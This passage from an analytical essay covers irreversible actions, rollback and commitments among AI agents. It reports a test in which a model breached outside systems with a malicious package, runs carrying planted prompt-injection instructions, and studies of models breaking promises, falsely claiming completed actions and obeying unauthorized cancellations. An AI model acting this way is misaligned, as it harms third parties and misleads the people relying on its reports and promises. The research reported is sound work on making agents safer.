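Information can also go stale. By December, A's forecast for October no longer helps B set October prices, though B keeps whatever it earned from the forecast earlier. The forecast may still help B guess next year's demand, because shops tend to run short in the same seasons. In the notation above, the old message can still carry information about a new secret. How quickly the exposure fades depends on the data. Information about C's spare capacity may be worthless to A after a day, while customers' addresses stay accurate for years and a genetic test result lasts for life.

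A duty to delete data limits its future use. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organization to erase data about them in some circumstances. Article 19 requires the organization to tell anyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These rights belong to individuals, so A would need a contract to make B delete a business forecast.

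If B deletes the file before any person or program has read it, the deletion nearly restores A's position. Once B has used the forecast to set its prices, deleting it changes neither the prices nor what B's staff remember. A also has difficulty checking the deletion, because B can show that a file is gone from a particular database but cannot easily prove that no copy exists in a backup, a log or another agent's memory.

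Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit accidentally hands over privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. In US federal courts, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the sender notify the other side, which must then return, set aside or destroy the documents and all copies. The recipient may not use them until the court decides whether the privilege applies, and it must try to retrieve any it has passed on. If the court upholds the claim, it can order the documents returned and keep them out of evidence.

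After documents leak, the law can restore the sender's legal position almost completely. But the opposing lawyers who read them still know the sender's strategy, and may plan their questions around it without quoting the documents. Courts sometimes remove these lawyers from the case because they cannot be made to forget what they read. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), the Supreme Court of California upheld the disqualification of a legal team that had used its opponents' confidential notes.

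### The people whom the data describe

Many disclosures also lack the mutuality that set-off requires. When B sends C its customers' addresses, the customers are most at risk, and neither agent acts for them. The exchange is still not mutual if C sends B a list of its own customers in return, because each agent's customers then have to trust the other agent and receive nothing from the exchange.

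B and C could agree to release each other from all claims over the lists, but that agreement would not bind the customers, who may have their own claims against either company and may not know about the exchange. The patient in the scheduling workflow is in the same position, and so is John in Patil and colleagues' scenario. Three agents gave answers that together revealed his worries about his heart, and he took part in none of the conversations.

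## Actions that cannot be undone

B could keep A's forecast secret and still harm A, for example by deleting their shared order history or signing a contract that A never wanted. Some of these mistakes are easy to fix, and others are permanent. Computer scientists have studied the difference since the 1980s, first for databases and more recently for AI agents.

### Restoration, compensation and loss

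Exact restoration returns everything to its earlier state. For example, an agent that moves a file to the wrong folder can move it back. A compensating action repairs or makes up for an earlier action without fully restoring the earlier state. An agent that emails a customer the wrong price can send a correction, but the customer will still have read the wrong price. An action is irreversible if neither remedy exists, or if the only remedy costs far too much.

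Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible for a simple mathematical reason. Let d be the deletion, and write ∅ for the blank it leaves. Suppose some action r could restore any deleted file, so that r(d(x)) = x. Deletion leaves the same blank whatever the file contained, so for two different files x and y,

d(x) = d(y) = ∅.

Deletion turns two different states, x and y, into the same empty state ∅. A function r that reversed it would need r(∅) to be both x and y, which is impossible. A backup removes the problem because the starting state is then the pair (x, x), deletion leaves (∅, x), and the agent can copy the second entry back into the first.

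If two AI agents each delete the other's only copy of a file, they may have done equal harm, but both files are lost. An action can be cancelled only by an opposite action on the same thing, and the harm the other agent did usually affects something else.

### How a saga works

A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. A transaction that lasts for hours can hold up others who need the same records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions and letting other people's transactions run in between. If the sequence fails partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. DevPath's course page *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* labels the steps T₁ to T_N and pairs each Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ.

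Suppose that A is preparing a weekend sale for its shop.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Order goods from B for $900 | C₁: cancel for a $45 fee | A is $45 poorer |
| T₂ | Book C's lorry for $80 | C₂: cancel and lose a $20 deposit | A is $20 poorer |
| T₃ | Email customers about the sale | C₃: email a correction | Customers have read both emails |
| T₄ | Hire a market stall | None needed, because the step fails | Nothing |

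T₄ fails because every stall is taken. The system then runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A ends up with no goods on order, no lorry and no sale, as the saga guarantees. But A is $65 poorer, some customers may have cancelled other plans, and B has learned that A wanted the goods. If A had tried to hire the stall first, it would have lost nothing.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that once other transactions have used a transaction's results, compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the transaction had never happened. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. No formula determines whether the shop should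 cancel that order, whether it should keep the customer on the list, or whether it should give a refund or store credit, so someone has to write a policy for these decisions.

### Rollback for AI agents

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. The protection depends on which actions the model includes, so if it left out the correction to A's customers, the saga would end without anyone sending it.

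STRATUS, from Chen and colleagues, is a system of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. Kang and colleagues describe how it groups the agents' changes into bounded transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the fault determines whether a group of changes stands or an "Undo Agent" reverses it. This suits repairs to an operator's own servers, where most changes are to settings the operator controls, but A's emails and bookings changed things that belong to other people.

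Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes an instruction while the agent is still working. They separate what the agent has in its context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from what the agent has changed in the world. They then sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file and then deleting it leaves things as they were.
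- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

(The name of the first class is slightly misleading. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.)

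An agent may receive a new instruction that conflicts with an action it has already taken. If the action can be compensated for, someone has to bear the cost of doing so. If the action is irreversible, such as a settled payment, the agent cannot fully carry out the new instruction. A better planner does not help, because the action was complete before planning began.

But with a good rule, an agent can keep work that is still useful. Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, the agent finds the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, keeps everything before it, and compensates and replans from there. If an agent has compared prices, saved a draft itinerary and booked a hotel in Paris when its user decides on Lyon instead, it cancels the hotel but need not repeat research that still applies. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the rule produced results about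 as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. These runs are better evidence for the rule than for the claim about irreversible actions, because that claim follows directly from the definitions.

A system could also refuse any action that cannot be undone. Kang and colleagues' POLAR does this with hand-written notes on each tool, which sort actions into five tiers: an exact inverse, an inverse that works under stated conditions, compensation at a loss, an action that uses something up, and an effect outside the system. Actions in the last two tiers score zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80.

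In simulated customer service for an airline, this raised the average reward of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale of 0 to 1. Across three kinds of service, however, only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service improved. In retail, the reward of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, presumably because many customers wanted changes that POLAR blocked. The rewards measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocks prevented.

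*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called TaskVM. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists the steps it can restore, flags the effects it cannot compensate for automatically, and leaves the decision to the user. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two ordinary agents built on the same model failed in all 8 of theirs because they had no restore command.

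### Five classes and 536 tools

In their November preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified tools that agents can call and set three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

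Suppose A's agent puts the wrong prices on the shop's website. A can restore the old page because it has a saved copy and the password needed to publish it. But if a customer has already bought something at the wrong price, restoring the page does not undo the sale.

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes, from R0 to R4, and have labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

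| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
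| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without approval | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are restorable. Sending content to outsiders is always in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message, because the recipients may have read it. The classifier also puts any tool it does not recognize in R4 unless a trusted label says otherwise. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, so its counts do not measure what share of agents' actions are irreversible.

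The Model Context Protocol has labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools and got a different class for 118 of them. The labels have no way to mark compensation, so they do not distinguish a booking the agent can cancel for a fee from one it can never cancel.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks and checking where different rules would have paused the agent to ask for approval. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do harm. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

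A simple rule that requires approval whenever the agent writes something would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. The researchers' guard would have paused all 29. It also treats any action that could send data out after the agent has read some as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each.

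All 11 extra cases came from a simulated office chat system and depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the guard also pauses only 18. The replay is therefore better evidence about catching disclosures than about recovering from mistakes. It also cannot show whether a human would have refused the request or what the agent would have tried next.

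The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of them, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Of the 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable and 34 labeled irreversible. Sufi agreed with the draft label for only one of the restorable tools and for 30 of the irreversible ones.

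Some of the disagreement was about side effects. If changing a calendar entry also notifies the guests, the notification is not counted in the registry, while a stricter reviewer could say that outsiders have seen the change. Both authors work at Two Much Labs, the company behind the classifier, and no independent reviewer has rated the tools. The figure of 115 is therefore a rough guide. If the review is closer to the truth than the draft, exact restoration is even rarer than the table indicates.

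### Restoring an old state can erase later work

Suppose a shop has 100 chairs in stock and an agent wrongly deducts 30, leaving 70 on the record. A colleague then sells 20 chairs and changes the record to 50. If the agent restores the old record, the count returns to 100 and the sale is no longer recorded. If the agent instead adds 30, the count becomes 80, which is correct.

Adding 30 works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. The same is true of money, so a debt and the opposite debt still cancel when other payments come between them. Most actions do not have this property. Suppose the shop automatically orders 100 more chairs whenever the record falls below 60. The colleague's sale triggers an order, and adding 30 to the record afterwards does not cancel that order.

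Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing its result with what the other transactions would have produced without the mistaken one. Without the mistake, the shop would have 80 chairs and no order, but after the correction it has 80 chairs and another 100 on the way. The stricter remedy is to undo everything that relied on the wrong number, but this can spread from one transaction to the next and would undo the colleague's valid sale.

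Waghmare and Sufi tested how well an agent's changes to files and databases can be undone. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy to undo the agent's edit also erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, it left the conflict for a human to resolve.

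In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact starting state but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Rollback can therefore create a new exposure. If A and B share a record, A could destroy B's work while correcting a mistake in good faith.

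### Internal state and external effects

Most research on agents with long memories does not deal with rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving information and only 27 offer any way to roll back. None reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. The survey is not a complete count of the field, but its searches targeted rollback and similar topics, so the low number is unlikely to come from overlooking them.

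Even the 27 systems have very different abilities. A system may correct a fact in its own memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect outside itself, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think that almost certainly fewer than 27 can undo outside effects.

Rolling back an agent's memory can make the external effects worse. Suppose A pays B and then crashes, and its operator restores a checkpoint from before the payment. A no longer has a record of paying, so it may pay again. Ding and colleagues note that a restored agent often words its new request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as a new one. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate record of external actions that the rollback does not erase.

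An incident at Anthropic had external effects that could not be undone. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the company had disclosed breaches during misconfigured evaluations. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Taking down such a package stops new downloads, and resetting the model erases its memory of the test, but neither undoes the code's execution. The owners of the 15 systems, who had never agreed to take part in the evaluation, can inspect and rebuild them, but this takes work.

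### What the other party can restore

Zhai et al. and Yang et al. class a settled payment as irreversible, yet money is the easiest thing to net. The payer cannot take the money back, but the recipient can return the same amount. The reversibility classes describe what an agent can undo by itself, whereas netting depends on what its counterparty does.

Suppose A pays B $900 for folding chairs and then finds that it ordered the wrong model. B takes the chairs back and refunds the $900, which restores most of A's position. But if the carrier, C, charged A $80 each way, A has still lost $160, and perhaps some sales while it had no chairs.

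If B had also bought $900 worth of identical chairs from A by mistake, the two orders would cancel. If B had bought tables instead, only the prices would cancel, and each party would still have furniture it did not want.

Reversing the payment does not by itself reverse the purchase. If A got its $900 back and kept the chairs, B would be out of pocket. Services are harder to reverse because there is nothing to send back. If C refunded the $160, its driver would still have spent the day on the road. If A had paid a builder to demolish a shed and given the wrong address, a refund would not rebuild the shed, although damages might pay for a new one.

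Suppose a laboratory borrows 5 milliliters of an antibody from a neighbor, and its agent tells a robot to add it to the wrong cells. Nobody can separate the antibody out again. POLAR scores actions like this, which use something up, at zero. The neighbor could supply another 5 milliliters, and the laboratory could repeat the experiment with new cells. That would compensate for the mistake, but it would not recover the first dose, the original cells or the time. If the agent had instead used up the only sample of a patient's tumor, the neighbor could not replace it.

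Suppose the neighbor had also borrowed 5 milliliters of the same antibody from the laboratory and wasted it too. Their duties to replace it would cancel because the doses are interchangeable, but together they would still have destroyed 10 milliliters.

Suppose C damages goods worth $500, and B's agent files a court claim that wrongly admits B packed them badly. In US federal courts, B can amend its claim once within a short period without permission, but after that it needs C's written consent or the court's permission. An amendment would correct the document, but C would still have read the admission.

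Restoring a waived right depends heavily on the counterparty. If B's agent accepts $50 in full settlement of a $500 claim against C, B gives up the other $450. C could agree to revive the claim but has little reason to. If C had also mistakenly given up a $450 claim against B, the two losses would offset each other, because both are claims for money. But if C had instead given up its right to refuse weekend deliveries, B would gain some convenience and still not have its $450.

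Whether a missed deadline can be undone may depend on whom it protects. The time limit for bringing a claim mainly protects the defendant, and courts in England and the United States generally apply it only if the defendant raises it. So if B sues C too late, C can restore B's chance of winning by not raising the time limit.

Some deadlines limit the power of the court itself, so the other party cannot waive them. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge mistakenly gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days but after the 14 had passed. The US Supreme Court ruled that the appeal was too late and that courts could not make an exception for fairness. If both sides miss such a deadline, neither can appeal, and the judgment stands.

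## Promises about future behavior

An agent that accepts a settlement acts once, but it may have to keep a promise for months. A behavioral commitment is a promise by or for an agent to act, or refrain from acting, in a stated way over time. A, B and C might make any of the following:

- Confidentiality: B promises A not to pass on the demand forecast.
- Exclusivity: A promises to buy its cleaning products only from B.
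- Priority: C promises to serve B first when lorries are scarce.
- Continued service: C promises to deliver to A every Friday until June.
- A conditional promise: B will send all its parcels through C if C holds its rates.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) specifies a commitment by who owes what action to whom, on what condition, by when, and what would release them from it. A debt of $900 also fits this description, so the description alone does not explain why debts, unlike promises, cancel out.

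### Two meanings of "opposite"

If A and B owe each other $900, each owes the same thing, so they can offset the debts. Mutual promises of confidentiality lack this symmetry. If B promises to keep A's forecast secret and A promises to keep B's wholesale costs secret, A's silence about the costs does nothing to protect the forecast. Only B can provide the silence A needs, which makes B's promise similar to the personal obligations that the UNIDROIT rules exclude from set-off.

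An opposite promise could also mean a promise to do the reverse. Suppose B promises A to keep the forecast secret and then promises a data broker to hand it over. B is now bound by both promises and has to break one, so the second does not offset the first.

### One hundred pallet spaces

Several promises leave an agent only the actions that all of them permit, and sometimes there are none. Suppose C has 100 pallet spaces on Friday's lorry and has promised at least 70 to A and at least 50 to B. If a and b are the numbers of spaces that A and B receive, C needs

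a ≥ 70, b ≥ 50 and a + b ≤ 100.

The first two conditions require at least 120 spaces, so C cannot meet all three.

| What C keeps | Spaces for A | Spaces for B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to A only | 70 to 100 | At most 30 |
| Promise to B only | At most 50 | 50 to 100 |
| Both promises | Impossible | Impossible |

C cannot solve the problem by making another promise, but it could raise its limit of 100 spaces by hiring 20 more from another haulier. This works if A and B care only that their goods arrive, but not if C promised A that C's own driver would handle them. Alternatively, A or B could agree to accept less than C promised.

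If A already owed C 20 identical spaces on the same day, the two could net those in kind, leaving C owing A only 50 spaces and able to keep both promises. This is ordinary netting of standardized capacity, but it would not work for a promise to serve A first.

Checking promises in pairs can miss a conflict. If C promises 40 spaces to each of three customers, any two promises need only 80 spaces, but all three need 120. Conflicts can also depend on events. C may have promised A "up to 70 spaces" because A usually asks for 40. On most Fridays C can keep both promises, and it has a problem only when both customers ask for the full amount in the same week.

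### Release by consent

The closest thing to netting is for two parties to release each other from their promises. Suppose A has promised to buy cleaning products only from B, and B has promised not to supply any other shop on A's street. A then finds a cheaper supplier, and B finds a second customer on the street. Each would give up the other's promise to be free of its own, so they agree to cancel both, and neither is exposed to a breach.

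Unlike set-off, this requires both A and B to agree, because no calculation can show that B gets full value for giving up A's promise. If B loses its second customer, B may want to hold A to the deal, and is entitled to. In a larger group, everyone who would lose a promise has to consent, so one refusal can stop the whole exchange.

A third party's reliance can also prevent two parties from cancelling a promise. Suppose the contract between A and C says that C will carry cakes for D, a bakery next door, and that D may enforce this. D then buys a freezer and takes orders. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, A and C generally cannot cancel D's right without its consent if C knows that D has relied on it, or should have foreseen that D would. The contract can provide otherwise. If D had merely noticed that C's lorry came every Friday, it would normally have no such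 right, and A and C could release each other even if D had already bought the freezer.

Agents often misjudge who can release them from a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, simulated a workplace chat in which an assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final. Only Alice, someone she names, or someone the operator's policy authorizes can release the assistant. In some runs, another colleague told it not to bother. When the operator had no policy on cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of these runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, mostly without asking Alice. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

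A one-paragraph policy stating who could cancel a promise raised the share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers scripted the colleagues' messages, and real colleagues might object sooner. But accepting a release from the wrong person would matter between companies too, because the agent would still owe what it promised.

### Hostages

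Some exposures are useful because they remain outstanding. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the old practice of exchanging hostages, which gave each side a reason to keep its word. He also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe the promise. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose the victim if he talked.

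Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A firm that invests in equipment useful only for one customer is at that customer's mercy. If the customer makes a similar investment in the relationship, both lose if it ends, so both have a reason to continue it.

Secrets that two agents hold about each other can also secure a promise. Suppose A and B could each gain $300 by breaking their exclusivity deal. B holds A's forecast and A holds B's wholesale costs, and publishing either would cost its owner $500. If each expects the other to publish after a breach, breaking the deal would bring a net loss of $200, so both are better off keeping it. Now suppose a clearing body treats the two $500 exposures as equal and opposite, and has both agents delete what they hold. Even if the deletion works perfectly, it also removes the threat of publication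 that secured the deal, so each agent can now gain $300 by breaking it.

Netting could safely remove part of the exposure. If the agents had posted $500 deposits instead of secrets, each deposit could be cut to $350 and still exceed the $300 an agent could gain by breaking its promise. Secrets are seldom as easy to divide as deposits.

Hostages also have drawbacks. The threat works only if A believes that B would publish, and publishing may bring B nothing except a lawsuit. An accidental leak harms the secret's owner but also removes the threat, since the other side has nothing left to reveal. Williamson warned that the holder may prefer to keep a valuable hostage, so the best hostage is something the giver values and the holder does not. By that standard A's forecast is a poor hostage, because B can profit from it even if A keeps every promise. Customers' addresses are worse, since much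 of the harm from publishing them would fall on the customers.

### Programs that read each other

If two agents make conditional promises, with A cooperating only if B does and B only if A does, it seems that one of them has to go first. Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, avoids this by having each party submit a program that can read the other's code before acting.

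The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who simply choose actions both defect and get 1 each.

Now let both players submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A player that submits anything else faces a defecting CliqueBot and earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

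Each program's cooperation depends on the other's, so a clearing body that cancelled the two promises as equal and opposite would also end the cooperation. Replacing both programs with ones that always defect would cut each player's payoff from 3 to 1.

CliqueBot depends on an exact match between programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early constructions of this kind are fragile. An added space would end the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program, DupocBot, which cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit on the proof's length is high enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends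 on a proof about the other.

Reading code has worked less well in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing opponents' code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even with the programs' descriptive names and comments removed.

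Companies also rarely show each other everything that determines how their agents behave. An agent may know only the other agent's model family. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more as they were able to learn more about each other. A and B could therefore make their promises more credible by revealing how their agents work, but this would be another disclosure that neither could take back.

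### Whether agents keep their word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told models that they had publicly announced a certain move in a game, then asked what they would actually do. The prompt also told them to maximize their payout. Across nine models and six games, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took the chance to profit from breaking the promise in 72.9% of cases where doing so did the group no harm, but in only 38.4% of cases where it came at the group's expense. Most of the models' written reasoning showed little sign that they recognized they were breaking a promise.

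The researchers had assigned these announcements, so the models were not going back on their own words. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements and play in groups of five for ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in one where someone had to volunteer to accept a lower reward. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. A model's good record in one kind of deal is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its word in another.

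Some of these broken promises did no harm. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, usually by saying they would order the expensive dish and then choosing the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7%, but all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. Still, a supplier planning its stock could not have relied on either model's announcements.

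Experience sometimes made models more likely to keep their word. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the dining game, but only 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. Mixing models from different companies also led to differences in payoff, because some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. These differences appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

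Models in both experiments could make and break announcements without penalty. The results therefore show how some models behave when nothing enforces their promises, and are weaker evidence about models that know their principals could be sued. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested.

### Lost memory and new models

An agent can also make a promise it has no means of keeping, which Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment. An assistant that says it will remind a user tomorrow may not run again until the user writes. It may lack the memory or tools to do what it promised, or it may promise that a colleague will call even though it cannot instruct anyone.

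One study gave models 293 requests to act later. Four small open models, which had no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and claimed to have already done something they had not done in 8.7%. The automated checker reported too many failures, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after a correction based on human labels. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses, but it also judged the answers.

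Telling the small models what they could not do cut their failures to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information did not change the failure rate. The models did not use the tool for about 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

Even an agent with the right tools may lose track of a promise. In the workplace simulation by Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one type of request left out necessary text. When Alice cancelled a request, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the cancellation but carried out the request anyway in 69% of runs.

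The researchers then let agents keep a written list of their promises. With the list but no policy on who could cancel a promise, Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped acting on promises it had been released from, but agents also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. With both the list and the policy, gpt-6-luna responded correctly in 83% of runs, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

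Replacing an agent's model can change how it treats the same promise, fixing one fault while making another worse. Wei and colleagues did not switch models partway through, but their comparison of two Qwen models suggests this could happen. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, sometimes carried out promises that Alice had directly cancelled, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. But when the message came from someone with no right to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise without checking in 64% of runs, compared with 18% for the smaller model.

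If B's operator replaces its model and loses the old conversations, the new model has no record of B's promise to keep A's forecast secret. It may have the forecast in a database and no reason to withhold it. B's principal still owes A confidentiality, because neither replacing the model nor losing its memory releases the principal from the promise.

### Who owes the promise

Schelling observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since others would otherwise have little reason to believe its promises. An AI agent lacks this advantage. US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons, according to an article on agents' digital wallets published by Mondaq, a website for legal commentary. An agent therefore cannot owe damages or own the money to pay them. Courts attribute its acts to a person or company, usually by treating a transaction within the agent's delegated authority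 as the user's own.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms, so a deal can bind a company without approval from any of its staff.

It can be hard to settle whether an agent had the authority to make a promise. A company may tell an agent only to "reduce expenses", and the agent may then promise one supplier all the company's business for three years. A court would have to decide whether such a broad instruction covered that promise. If an agent causes harm, the injured party may also have a claim against the developer or the platform operator.

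### The Legal Context Protocol

Even when the law is clear, the parties may disagree about which terms their agents accepted. The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard for recording those terms. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a company that uses blockchains to secure legal documents, announced it on 24 June in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

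The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast from the month before, explains how the system works. A seller publishes its terms at a known web location, where a buyer's agent can find and verify them. The system then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and stores it with the payment. In a later dispute, the parties can check a document against the hash to see whether it contains the terms that applied.

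In the podcast's example, a configuration error causes a manufacturer's purchasing agent to accept terms that require the manufacturer to cover its suppliers' losses from third-party claims, even when the suppliers are at fault. The agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend, and on Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By the time anyone notices, the company has ratified most of the deals, meaning it is bound by them because it accepted their benefits with notice of the terms. The protocol would give the company and its suppliers a reliable record to argue from, but it would not prevent the mistake.

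Sellers can include a clause on how to resolve disputes, but the protocol does not require one. It also does not correct a model's mistakes or establish whether an agent had authority to accept the terms. Because the hash goes with a payment, the protocol suits promises made in a sale better than promises exchanged without payment, such as mutual confidentiality. A record of the terms also does not show that a party can meet them. C could record its promises to A and B perfectly and still be 20 pallet spaces short on Friday.

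## Damage to reputation

If C leaves some of A's goods behind on Friday, A may tell other shops that C is unreliable, and C may lose customers. If C replies in public that A pays late, A's other suppliers may start asking for cash in advance. The harm to A does not offset the harm to C, because it does not bring back C's customers.

An agent's reputation is what other parties believe about it, so A cannot release C from a bad reputation the way it can release C from a debt owed to A. Every shop that read the complaint decides for itself whom to trust. Even if A and C dropped all legal claims against each other, including any for defamation, the shops would still believe what they had read.

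Equal damage to two rivals' reputations sometimes leaves their competitive positions unchanged. If a town has only two carriers and every shop must use one of them, a bad report about each may not change their shares of the business. But if shops can collect their own goods, both carriers lose customers. And if either report is false, shops are choosing with worse information, even if the shares stay the same.

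### What a rating averages

A good report partly makes up for a bad one in an average rating, so ratings look like a counterexample. Suppose A and C each have nine good reports, then quarrel, and each posts a bad report about the other.

| Stage | A's rating | C's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quarrel | 9 of 9 good, 100% | 9 of 9 good, 100% | 0 points |
| A reports C | 100% | 9 of 10 good, 90% | 10 points |
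| C reports A | 9 of 10 good, 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| C earns ten more good reports | 90% | 19 of 20 good, 95% | 5 points |

After both reports the difference is zero again, but each party has lost ten points. Later good reports about C raise its rating because they are further evidence about C, but they do not help A or remove the bad report about C. C needs 90 good reports after the quarrel to reach 99%, and it can never get back to 100%. That is reasonable if the complaint was true, but if it was false, the good reports only dilute the error.

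A score that subtracts bad reports from good ones can hide how many were bad. The auction site eBay calculated its feedback score this way, as Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels explain in *Engineering Trust* (2012). A trader with 60 good ratings and 50 bad ones had the same score, 10, as a trader with 10 good ratings and no bad ones.

### Mutual feedback withdrawal on eBay

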